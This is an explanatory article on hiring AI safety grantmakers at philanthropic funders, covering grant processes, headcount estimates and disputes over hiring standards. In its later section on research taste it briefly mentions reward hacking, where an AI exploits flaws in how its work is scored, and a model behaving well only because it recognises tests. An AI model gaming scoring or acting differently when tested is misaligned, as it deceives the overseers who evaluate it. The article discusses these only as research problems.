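# Recruiting programme managers with alignment expertise for philanthropic funders

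## What does a programme manager for AI safety research do?

Technical AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Much of it happens inside frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest is done by universities, nonprofit research groups and independent researchers, many of whom depend on grants from philanthropic foundations. A programme manager at a funder decides, formally or in practice, which work outside the laboratories gets money. Only a few dozen people worldwide do this job for AI safety.

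Funders use a confusing range of titles for this job. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest philanthropic funder in the field, hires at four levels, according to its 2026 job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. Senior program associates investigate possible grants and develop ideas for new ones. Associate program officers do the same with more autonomy and look after a sub-area of the team's strategy. Program officers own a large part of that strategy, and senior program officers run a whole area or a small team. Staff at all four levels are also called "grantmakers". Other funders use titles such as "fund manager" or "programme director".

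The last of these titles usually means that the funder follows the ARPA model, named after the US defence research agency. The funder hires an expert for a fixed term, who designs a programme, picks its projects and can stop those that are not working. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, works this way. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, a programme manager recommends a grant and someone more senior approves it, though the difference is smaller than it sounds.

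### One grant from first contact to follow-up

Around the end of 2024, the researcher Jason Gross asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 to pay for the computing time for one experiment, and he ended up with $1 million. Jake Mendel, the programme manager he asked, describes their conversations and the outcome in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps around them.

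A grant there normally starts when a programme manager spots a person or organisation worth funding and arranges a first conversation. If the idea still looks good, the programme manager writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. This early check saves everyone time by keeping applicants from preparing detailed budgets for work leadership would never back. Staff often skip the note when the proposal came through an open call or renews an earlier grant at about the same size. Some senior staff also have a small discretionary pool from which they can recommend grants without the standard approval.

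The programme manager then carries out a grant investigation, checking the proposal, its people and its budget. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for complex and multi-year commitments. The programme manager asks what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter and what could go wrong. Trevor Levin, who funds AI policy work, says in Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) that he asks early on which single piece of evidence would be most likely to change his mind, and looks for that first. If a proposal looks weak but lies outside his own knowledge, a fifteen-minute call with the right expert may settle the question. If he is worried that a project lead has too many commitments, he talks to the lead.

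Programme managers also ask what applicants would do with grants of different sizes, and this question often starts to change the proposal. Mendel spoke to Gross several times and pushed him to make bigger plans. Rajashree Agrawal soon joined the talks, which led to the $1 million grant for Gross and Agrawal to start something ambitious in formal software verification. This means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. They founded a company, Theorem, which got into the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. Mendel says the founders think it very unlikely that they would have aimed so high without the grant. This is a single case, chosen for a post recruiting programme managers, and the company's success with investors doesn't show whether it makes AI systems safer. Still, the hundredfold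 increase in the size of the request suggests that programme managers do more than accept or reject applications.

After the investigation, the programme manager writes a fuller recommendation for a manager and senior leadership. They discuss it and decide, usually within a week or two and without going back to the applicant. Occasionally the discussion leads to a substantial change, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire, and the programme manager takes the revised plan back to the applicant first.

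Formal approval comes after that, and mostly happens outside Coefficient Giving. The organisation that employs most of its staff generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the legal checks and formally decides. Over 99.5% of grants that reach this stage are funded, and most of the exceptions are cases where the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. So the decision is effectively made earlier, by the programme manager and the senior staff who read the recommendation. The 99.5% figure doesn't measure how often senior staff overrule a programme manager. But in its late 2025 advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving told applicants that the team expects to rely heavily on their inside views (judgements based on their own understanding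 of the subject rather than deference to others) about individual grants and often about whole research agendas. A chief executive with many other responsibilities is in no position to second-guess a recommendation about, say, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities elsewhere. After payment, the programme manager checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months. By default Coefficient Giving does not ask grantees for formal written reports. When the grant is about to run out, an eligible grantee goes through another investigation, with more weight on what the first grant achieved.

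### Passive and active grantmaking

Passive grantmaking means evaluating and reshaping the proposals that applicants send in. Chris Bakerlee, for example, works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, under much the same procedures as his colleagues in AI safety. ERA, which runs research fellowships, approached him with a plan for a new fellowship on the overlap between AI and biology. According to Coefficient Giving, he tested ERA's assumptions, asked colleagues about its track record, considered how the fellowship might do harm, requested more information and advised on the fellowship's structure. The process took slightly less than two months from proposal to grant.

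In active grantmaking, by contrast, the programme manager identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and finds someone to lead it. Bakerlee also gives a small example of this. He asked a contact at another organisation whether they had met anyone interesting at a recent event. The contact pointed him to a master's graduate in Europe who had expertise in a field his team cares about but had not applied for funding. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, he recommended several months of full support so that the graduate could leave a job and move into biosecurity.

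That grant took little time to make because it paid for one person. Creating an organisation takes far longer. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, describes the steps in his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026): find a critical gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard of AI companies, headhunt a strong founder and help that founder start quickly. He concedes that this takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and his team closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. The team has also tried to divide the work by advertising, in Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, for recruiters whose whole job is to headhunt founders for the programme managers.

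Part of a programme manager's job is to find gaps in the research. Abbey Chaver, who funds work on AI security, began by mapping the lines of research that seemed necessary and estimating how many people were working on each. Those with too few people became her list of projects to start. This work is closer to research than to administration, and an error in the map would affect every grant based on it.

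Passive and active grantmaking overlap in practice. A request for proposals (RFP), a published call for the research a funder wants to support, involves both, because the applications come from outside but the programme manager has already decided what they should be about. Mendel says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing RFPs, pitching research agendas to promising researchers and steering applicants towards bolder or better-aimed plans. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with Mendel's team, writing one section of an RFP usually involves a time-consuming literature review and getting the opinions of many outsiders.

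### Work that is neither

Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in early 2026 after two and a half years, guesses that he spent a third of his time on things other than making grants, though he says colleagues may have had a very different experience. He spent that third advising grantees on strategy, writing memos on which areas his own organisation should prioritise, introducing people who might work together, suggesting candidates for grantees' vacancies, talking to other funders, and hiring and training new grantmakers.

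Levin described a recent Tuesday when he had one long call with an applicant for a large grant and spent two hours finishing a recommendation. He spent much of the rest of the day on requests for his opinion of other people's proposals, job referrals, a conversation with another funder about investigating something together, and a call with a grantee about what would count as success.

Coefficient Giving's team for projects that matter most if very powerful AI arrives soon has moved further beyond grantmaking. It treats grants as only one of its tools, and its staff may just as easily incubate an organisation or work with a company.

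### What the job requires

The job requires technical judgement, contacts among researchers, and experience of funding. These matter at different stages of a grant.

A programme manager's network largely determines who comes to their attention. Bakerlee found the graduate by asking one acquaintance a single question. But technical judgement also affects the proposals that come in. A colleague of Mendel's commented under his post that proposals in interpretability and theory had been better because Mendel had contributed to those sections of the RFP, and that the colleague could not have written them as well.

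The most obvious use of technical judgement during the investigation is to tell whether a proposed experiment is feasible, whether it is new, and whether anyone would learn much from it. Programme managers use their network to find references and the expert for the fifteen-minute call. Funding experience helps them judge whether the budget is sensible, whether the organisation has a functioning board, and whether the grant is small enough that another month of checking would be a waste. Not every programme manager needs to be able to answer all of these questions. On large grants, Mendel often pairs with a generalist who takes over the non-technical side.

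Reshaping a proposal takes technical judgement, a network and funding experience. The programme manager has to see which larger version of the project is credible, know someone who could help lead it, and turn the result into a grant of the right length and size. The network matters less for the written recommendation, which has to explain a technical bet to people who do not know the field. Mendel's colleague noticed that programme managers who know an area well work faster and are more comfortable defending grants in it. After the grant is paid, technical judgement lets the programme manager tell from a half-yearly phone call whether the results are good, and funding experience helps with the unpleasant task of declining to renew a grant.

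A network also has drawbacks. Programme managers are often close to the people they fund, and Coefficient Giving requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could create a conflict. A critic who had three calls with the organisation commented under Mendel's post that most researchers who talk to programme managers are trying to get money for something specific. That makes these conversations a poor way to learn what the researchers really think about the field.

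Employers do not weigh the three equally. Mendel's team looks for people who could succeed in a research career, and counts published safety research as useful but not essential. Coefficient Giving does not generally require technical expertise for its governance and biosecurity posts. It does not insist on previous grantmaking experience in either case. Employers seem to expect people to learn grantmaking on the job.

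### Who employs programme managers

The table gives the main employers, with size and type of post where these are known.

| Employer | Kind of funder | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic funder and adviser to donors | Three technical grantmakers in late 2025; full-time and permanent |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with its own AI programme | Six AI grantmakers in November 2025 |
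| Astralis Foundation | Newer and smaller philanthropic funder | Growing in 2026; Hazell's next employer |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Makes both grants and investments | Size not known |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Fund open to applications all year round | Fund managers |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Size not known |
| ARIA | UK public body on the ARPA model | Programme directors on fixed terms |

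Some funders also use part-time recommenders or regrantors, who are not on staff and allocate a budget at their own discretion. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body like ARIA, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. It typically gives between £50,000 and £1 million per project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

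The biggest new competitor for staff is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued that stake at around $130 billion in March and reported that the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within the year on AI risks, health and community programmes. Jacob Trefethen, one of the Foundation's first senior hires, came from Coefficient Giving, though he was hired to run life sciences.

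OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes a founding grantmaker for AI safety, with at least three years in the field, who will investigate grants and recommend them to the board. The duties include identifying "the most important projects and organizations that need to exist". Coefficient Giving's 2026 advertisement uses exactly the same phrase, and the two funders are clearly looking for the same kind of person. The Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* covers at least two more founding posts, and its *Program Director, Formal Methods* is for a specialist in the techniques that Theorem's work relies on.

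Donors from Anthropic are the other source of demand. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of its stock-market debut, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. AI safety will get only some of this, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But people with that much to give tend to want advice, and the advisers come from the same small pool. Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advert *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships* was for a role working with major donors in the San Francisco Bay Area, many of them with deep technical backgrounds in AI. It described the ideal candidate as someone who could already do a program officer's job but would rather work with donors.

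## How scarce are the people who can do the job?

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety grantmakers. The figure most people quote comes from *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), which estimates that there were 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide in March 2026, counting only people who investigate and recommend grants. Hazell produced this estimate in twenty minutes and calls it low-confidence. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles, he gets perhaps 70 to 90. Later writers mostly repeat his figure, which doesn't confirm it. But he had just left Coefficient Giving and presumably knew many of these people, and even if the narrower estimate is too low by a factor of two, the total is at most 120.

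Counts for single funders are more reliable. Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025, after tripling in a year. Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring. Growth looks slower over a longer period. Hazell compared archived staff lists for Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk teams and found that programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or roughly 25% to 35% a year.

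### Money per grantmaker

Funding has grown faster than that. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, a figure it shared with the guide's author but had not published. Its technical team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, according to Jake Mendel, though the team's job advertisement said over $130 million. Coefficient Giving reports over $140 million for its governance team as well.

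Luke Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expects Good Ventures to fund about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. The job advertisement he was promoting gives the same sum for AI and biosecurity together, so the AI share may be somewhat smaller, though it would still probably be at least double the 2025 figure.

Estimates of how much money each grantmaker handles vary a lot:

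| Who is covered | Per grantmaker per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field, 2026 | About $17–33 million | Hazell's forecast of at least $1 billion, divided by his 30 to 60 people |
| Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk teams | More than $10 million on average | Its May 2026 advertisement |
| Coefficient Giving's technical team, 2025 | About $47 million | $140 million divided by three investigators |
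| A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving | More than $30 million, plausibly more than $100 million | Muehlhauser's forecast for the first year |

The last row deserves the most suspicion, because it comes from a recruiting post and suggests that newcomers will handle several times the minimum average in the advertisement. A grantmaker's total can also include money that would have been granted without them, such as a large renewal for an established organisation that any colleague would have approved.

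The technical team's figures are more informative. Its headcount tripled and its grants grew 3.5 times, so each investigator handled slightly more money than before. You'd expect this if staff numbers were limiting spending, but it's weak evidence, since a funder that has decided to spend more will also hire more people. Mendel thinks the quality of the grants held up, but this is his own team's judgement of its work.

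How many more grantmakers the field will need depends largely on the new money from AI companies. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. Most of that would go to causes other than AI safety. But if each grantmaker handles $10–30 million a year, every additional $1 billion a year for AI safety would require 33 to 100 more grantmakers. By Hazell's low estimate, that is at least as many as work in the field now.

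Grantmakers would be short of money again if fortunes tied to AI companies crashed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the frontier laboratories are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that some of the field's established donors are also heavily exposed. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher.

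### The hiring rounds

When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel his job in 2024, it told him that he was the only candidate left and that nobody else would get an offer if he declined. A year later his team wanted three or four more technical grantmakers, and he thought it far from obvious that enough applicants would meet its standard. He blames a shortage of applicants. The team wants people who could succeed in research, and most of them want to stay in research. Many who know the field well already have jobs they like. Some researchers who look excellent on paper lack something the job requires.

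Muehlhauser reports the same pattern in governance hiring, where rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned. According to *New roles on my team*, the organisation was already recruiting for more than 20 posts on catastrophic risks at once when it was still called Open Philanthropy.

The May 2026 hiring round produced the most confusing evidence. Coefficient Giving advertised more than ten roles across five teams, then extended the deadline from 17 May to 24 May because, according to Muehlhauser, it had not received enough applications. A commenter on his post later quoted Coefficient Giving's rejection email, which mentioned over 1,500 applications, and concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary.

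Both statements can be true. Coefficient Giving hasn't said how many applications it had when it extended the deadline, and some of the 1,500 presumably arrived in the extra week. The round also covered very different jobs. Applications from generalists don't help fill the posts for a China specialist, who had to be fluent in Mandarin, or an expert in AI information security. The total is also a poor measure of quality, because Coefficient Giving explicitly urged people who doubted their qualifications to apply. Even the commenter, who was angry about the process, guessed that most applications came from people with no knowledge of the field and that AI had written many of them.

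The disagreement is about what share of applicants could do the job. If the round ended like earlier ones, with posts still empty, fewer than about one applicant in 150 was both good enough and willing to accept. The commenter thought it "extremely conservative" to assume ten qualified people per post, which would be at least 100 out of 1,500, or one in 15. Coefficient Giving could settle much of this by publishing how many candidates reached the final stage and how many of those it judged good enough.

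Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published even the number of people it hired. Its staff pages show some arrivals from around that time: one in April 2026 (*Ben Goldhaber*), one in May (*Ed Williams*) and one in June (*Samantha Wright*). The first two started before the round could have finished, and Wright, a senior hire who had previously funded climate communications, probably came through another process too. By July the organisation was advertising again, for the founding staff of a new team described in its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. The May round may have fallen short, or the plans may just have grown.

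The May round also provides no direct evidence about technical grantmakers, because the technical safety team wasn't part of it. Mendel complained that too few suitable people apply, whereas Hazell, who did a lot of hiring for the governance team, says many bright young people apply but often lack other traits the job needs. The shortage may well be worse on the technical side, but the public evidence for that is mostly Mendel's account.

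### What one person can do in a year

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows why a few dozen people might struggle to spend $1 billion well. Suppose a grantmaker works 1,800 hours a year and spends a third of them on other work (Hazell's guess for himself), leaving 1,200 hours. If a passive grant takes 20 to 40 hours, the grantmaker can make 30 to 60 a year. If starting a new project takes 200 to 400 hours, they can start only three to six.

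To give out $30 million a year, the passive grantmaker needs an average grant of $500,000 to $1 million. The active one needs to give $5 million to $10 million per project, which is a lot for a newly founded organisation. So a funder that shifts towards active grantmaking will usually need more staff even if its budget stays the same.

Sorting applications also takes time. 80,000 Hours says that one request for proposals can bring in 500 projects. Spending an hour on each would use over 40% of the 1,200 hours before anyone had properly investigated a grant.

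Hazell says he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. Muehlhauser describes a milder problem, in which the money usually sits in an account for another year. A year's delay matters little if very powerful AI is decades away, but if it's a few years away, as many at Coefficient Giving think is plausible, some of the money will arrive too late to be useful.

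Individual opportunities can also disappear much faster than that. Catherine Brewer, a governance grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major laboratory and started an organisation with seed money from Coefficient Giving. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if her team had been slower.

Each grant may take fewer hours as AI systems take over parts of the work. Coefficient Giving listed finding such uses for AI as a possible duty of one of its 2026 roles. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker, is trying to model parts of AI grantmaking and perhaps one day automate them. In *Open Thread 456*, in October 2026, he asked people who know the field to put values on about 80 possible achievements in AI safety, so the project seems to be at an early stage.

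### Could existing organisations take the money now?

Alexander is also the best-known sceptic of the claim that money goes unspent because funders lack staff. On 17 May 2026 he commented on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he could immediately name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million each: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He offered these as a quick proof of concept, not a considered list. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily to move millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of work. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or it doesn't and the Fund is doing harm and should stop.

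Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why an organisation he likes might still be short of money. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, so more money from there wouldn't help. It may be able to do some good with the money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects from its other grants. Its needs may have grown soon after its last grant, and his staff can't recheck every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. He also suspected that Alexander hadn't heard about some large grants that had just gone through. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, mostly within the past year.

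Only some of these reasons support hiring. More grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent checks, but they wouldn't help an organisation that wants other donors, or one whose next $10 million isn't worth spending. Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason is, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a lack of staff.

Alexander's suggestion of five $10 million grants would also move only $50 million, about 5% of the money Muehlhauser expects to move in 2026. Still, that is more than the technical team gave in all of 2024, and it would take very little staff time. If Coefficient Giving really can't move money quickly to groups it already knows and likes, part of the problem may be how thoroughly it investigates.

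Another commenter made roughly this point, asking why Coefficient Giving doesn't investigate less before hiring more. Someone replied that AI safety funders already seemed less rigorous than a year earlier, but stressed that this was a subjective impression. Muehlhauser's main answer to Alexander was that his team would spend most of the new staff time on strategy and active grantmaking. A quicker way to give more money to known organisations doesn't help much with that work.

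### Are there already enough grantmakers for the size of the field?

One commenter tried to test whether grantmakers are scarce by estimating their workload. Extrapolating from an earlier estimate, they guessed that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers. If an average organisation has ten staff (a number the commenter got by asking Claude), each grantmaker would cover about three organisations. That sounds manageable, particularly as many of the grants are renewals and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

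A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking only for themselves, replied under Muehlhauser's post that 1,400 was probably too low a count of the people working on AI safety, and that it was the wrong number to use because funders should also consider people who would do this work if someone funded them. Some grant renewals are quick, but in others the grantmaker spends time on the grantee's strategy or helps with important hires. Abbey Chaver, for instance, worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent information security problems, and Heron set up new programmes in response.

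The original commenter agreed that bringing new people into the field takes longer, but was otherwise unconvinced. They argued that the ratio of grantmakers to workers must be informative, because one grantmaker for every worker would obviously be too many. They considered the number of people who could in theory work on AI safety useless as a denominator, since it includes almost everyone alive. They added that if money is plentiful and good projects are rare, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

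Nobody in the exchange had a good benchmark for the ratio of grantmakers to workers. One participant thought one grantmaker for every 28 workers was rather few compared with fields like space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages. The same participant wondered whether part-time outside reviewers could do more of the work. Commenting on Hazell's post, Austin Chen guessed that there were about 1,000 workers and 20 per grantmaker, and suggested a comparison with venture capital. Hazell answered that the right ratio depends on how mature the field is and how much money is available, and that the number of workers depends on how many grantmakers can fund them.

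That last point probably makes the ratio inconclusive. A low number of workers per grantmaker could mean there are too many grantmakers, or that the existing ones haven't had time to build up the field. The ratio does suggest that looking after the current organisations shouldn't overwhelm 50 people. If there is a serious shortage, most of it must come from large new grants and new projects.

### Is the hiring bar too high?

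If an extra grantmaker can move tens of millions of dollars a year, leaving a post empty looks very expensive. Several commenters asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes does, but that it has a high bar for "fit for the role" and doesn't hire anyone who seems to fall below it, as far as it can tell in the limited time both sides put into a hiring round. He said there were several reasons for the bar and named one: managers' time is also scarce.

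The critics didn't think this was enough. One feared that some people set the bar too high out of vanity about whom they work with. Another called the empty posts a status game and said that a funder that turns away even one qualified person isn't short of talent. Practical suggestions included keeping rounds open longer, hiring slightly weaker candidates, and hiring more managers.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument on management time. If a weaker hire needs 200 hours a year of a manager's attention, the earlier illustrative figures imply that the manager makes 5 to 10 fewer passive grants. The team still gains if the new person makes more grants than that at similar quality, and a full-time grantmaker could make several times as many. Scarce management time justifies leaving a post empty only if the hire needs very close supervision, or if the manager would have used those hours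 for something much more valuable than ordinary grants.

This argument depends mostly on the phrase "at similar quality", and the better argument for a high bar is the risk of bad grants. A research organisation can check a new researcher's work before sharing it. According to Hazell, a grantmaker's mistakes are more serious and harder for a busy manager to catch, so it is reasonable for funders to be slow to hand over authority. Some grants also do harm, and 80,000 Hours heard from grantmakers who regret funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising approach. The argument for a high bar also depends on a separate question, which is how much grant quality varies between grantmakers.

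People inside Coefficient Giving are less sure about its hiring bar than the critics assume. Mendel expected his team to lower it slightly in late 2025. He thought lowering it a lot would have diffuse bad effects in the long run, which he didn't specify, but he conceded that the team might be making the wrong trade-off. Hazell thinks the organisation has probably hired too slowly, and that this affects the whole field because it does so much of the grantmaking.

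The hiring bar would be easier to defend with evidence about people near it. For example, Coefficient Giving could compare the later records of grantmakers it nearly rejected with those of its strongest candidates. If the nearly rejected group did almost as well, the bar is too high. No such comparison seems to be public.

### Senior people or junior people?

In April 2026 Alexander asked why funders couldn't just hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for charities. Hazell replied that these people do apply, but that it is harder to find relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience, who can manage others, set a strategy and build a team. Alexander took this to mean that grantmakers must be senior. A month later he complained that the job advertisements should have said so, because otherwise thousands of people put effort into applications that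 have no chance.

Muehlhauser didn't fully agree with Hazell. He wrote that senior posts and some specialist ones need years of experience, but that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university. He named four members of his team, including Hazell, who had joined that way, and said all of them had moved a lot of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. But he said a team can only take on so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers.

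Hazell then clarified that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior either. He meant that senior people are scarcer and that being bright isn't enough. So the two disagree less than the exchange first suggested. Junior people can do the job, but few who apply have all the traits it needs, and a team that hires many of them won't have enough people to manage them.

The shortage is slow to fix because new managers mostly have to come from the existing grantmakers, who need a few years to learn, or from senior people elsewhere in AI safety, whom their current employers also badly need. A governance grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argued that moving a senior person into grantmaking often does the field more harm than good. Experienced people from outside the field don't always succeed in the role, so it's usually better to hire someone young who shares the funder's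 aims and give them time to learn. The interviewee had also started young. The review also suggests that teams may not be able to grow much faster than Longview's did without losing quality, but it labels this a guess, and no funder has confirmed it.

Some senior hires come from outside the field. Wright, for example, came to AI governance from a climate foundation, after more than a decade running campaigns in film and media.

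### Does active grantmaking work?

Most arguments for more staff depend on active grantmaking. One commenter under Muehlhauser's post focused on this, asking when a funder should want more grantmakers. If money is scarce and there are many strong applicants, choosing between them doesn't take many people. If money and strong applicants are both plentiful, the existing staff can lower their standards a little and fund more, taking extra care to avoid harmful projects.

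The commenter thought that in 2026 there was plenty of money and too few strong applicants. If so, more people to read applications won't help much unless they can also create good projects that wouldn't otherwise exist. The commenter doubted they could, since building up a field is generally hard. Without better evidence, it might make more sense to fund ordinary training programmes, or for some grantmakers to switch to direct work.

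Someone who partly agreed replied that there may be more strong applicants than this suggests, but that funding them still isn't easy. Legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size, and donors attach restrictions. But they also found the evidence on active grantmaking confused, and could point to only a handful of possible successes.

A commenter with some experience of incubating projects worried that it's hard to pass on a vision, and that the people talented enough to carry it out are usually busy with something equally good. In that case, a capable person might do more by founding one organisation than by persuading others to found two. *What's wrong with grantmaking* adds that AI safety grantmakers are very busy, and that the method assumes they happen to know suitable founders.

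Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce too, but thinks grantmakers can find more of them with extra staff time. He says his team has had strong success with active grantmaking, much of it from founders outside its immediate network, but he doesn't name the projects. Hazell says many of the most impressive wins he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and suggests that people considering the job ask grantmakers privately.

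The public examples are encouraging, but they don't quite answer the objection. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to what became MATS, then a side project organised by students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. That was an excellent early grant, but the organisers already had the idea. 80,000 Hours describes a case closer to active grantmaking, in which Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had considered it before, and his advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead. Funders chose both examples themselves. To judge the method, you'd want a full list of the projects that grantmakers set out to create, including those that never found a founder or soon failed.

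A larger test began in September 2026 with Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 451*, founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, and more in exceptional cases. Coefficient Giving suggests specific ideas and lets founders come forward, which should save some of the time that headhunting takes. If each grantmaker can still start only three to six projects a year, each could fund at most $6–12 million of projects a year at the smaller size, or $60–120 million at the larger. The value of an extra grantmaker will depend a lot on how many projects deserve the larger sum.

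## How much does a programme depend on one person's judgement?

If any competent programme manager would back much the same projects, funders can fill vacancies quickly. But if a programme's results mostly reflect its manager's judgement, a weak hire would do serious damage, and it is worth searching longer for a strong one. Much of the dispute over the hiring bar is about which of these is true, and neither side has offered much evidence.

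Research taste is the ability to tell, before results exist, which problems, approaches and people are worth backing. A programme manager uses it to choose between finished proposals, but it also affects which proposals arrive, how applicants develop them, and which ones the manager can defend to the people who approve grants.

### From the call for proposals to the approval

The best-documented example is Coefficient Giving's work on interpretability and theory. Jake Mendel came to the funder from theoretical research, and a fellow grantmaker commented under *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that without him the team would have made fewer and less impactful grants in these two areas. Mendel made some of that difference before anyone had applied, by improving the request for proposals and starting projects that the colleague wouldn't have thought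 of or had time for.

Once applicants are in touch, the manager can steer them. In the main public example, Jason Gross's $10,000 request for computing time became a $1 million grant, and then the company Theorem. Telling Gross to think bigger took no special expertise, but Mendel also had technical reasons to want a bigger version of the project. He thought that formal verification could strengthen defences against misuse of AI, and that it might reduce reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. A manager with no opinion on either point would probably have funded the experiment as requested or turned it down.

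The colleague calls better choices between proposals "the obvious one" among Mendel's contributions and gives them the least space. They say more about the next stage, when a manager has to argue for a grant. A manager who is unsure of a subject will tend to put forward the safe proposals and drop the strange ones. Mendel's knowledge let the team make more grants in these areas, and more varied ones. A funder with poor judgement in an area should therefore make too few grants there, even if few of them are bad, and its records won't show which ones it missed.

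The colleague thinks the team probably neglects other areas as large as interpretability and theory because nobody on it knows them well. They argue that new grantmakers mostly take charge of new areas, and that this matters more than slightly better decisions in the old ones.

### How much the testimony is worth

All of this comes from people with an interest in the answer. Mendel was recruiting for his team, the colleague wanted readers to apply, and the founders who credit him with their ambition had received $1 million on his recommendation. The colleague says that Mendel funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety, and that he obviously had far more effect on the two areas than he would have had as a researcher. Neither Mendel nor the colleague lists the projects or says how many failed. We also don't know how many other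 applicants Mendel persuaded to pursue more ambitious plans that failed.

There's no comparison group either. Mendel was the last candidate left when he got his offer, so the alternative to hiring him was probably an empty post. The colleague is therefore comparing a specialist with no specialist. It's easy to believe that the specialist did better, but we learn little from this about how much two specialists would differ, which a funder needs to know to decide how picky to be.

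The critic who had three calls with Coefficient Giving doubts the judgement of the team as a whole. The critic thinks the organisation can fund work on the hard parts of alignment but mostly doesn't, because most of its grantmakers lack the technical understanding to recognise such work. "The hard parts" usually means problems that may appear only in systems far more capable than today's, such as a model that behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests. The critic partly exempts Mendel, who has "a fair amount of the picture".

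The critic partly blames organisational inertia, but also admits that the people they consider the best judges tend to be bad at describing mainstream experimental work in terms its supporters would accept. The critic thinks Coefficient Giving's staff probably find these people frustrating and discount what they say as a result. The critic guesses that one grantmaker who understood the hard parts and could get on with colleagues who disagreed would roughly double the amount of really well directed money, and might also change how the rest of the organisation thinks.

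This criticism is no better supported than the praise. The critic names no project that the team turned down and that later proved valuable, and had already sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten preferred candidates. But the criticism adds to the doubt about Mendel's view that grant quality held up as the team grew. If the team shares a blind spot, it will affect both which grants the team chooses and how it later assesses them.

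### What happens when one person can overrule the reviewers

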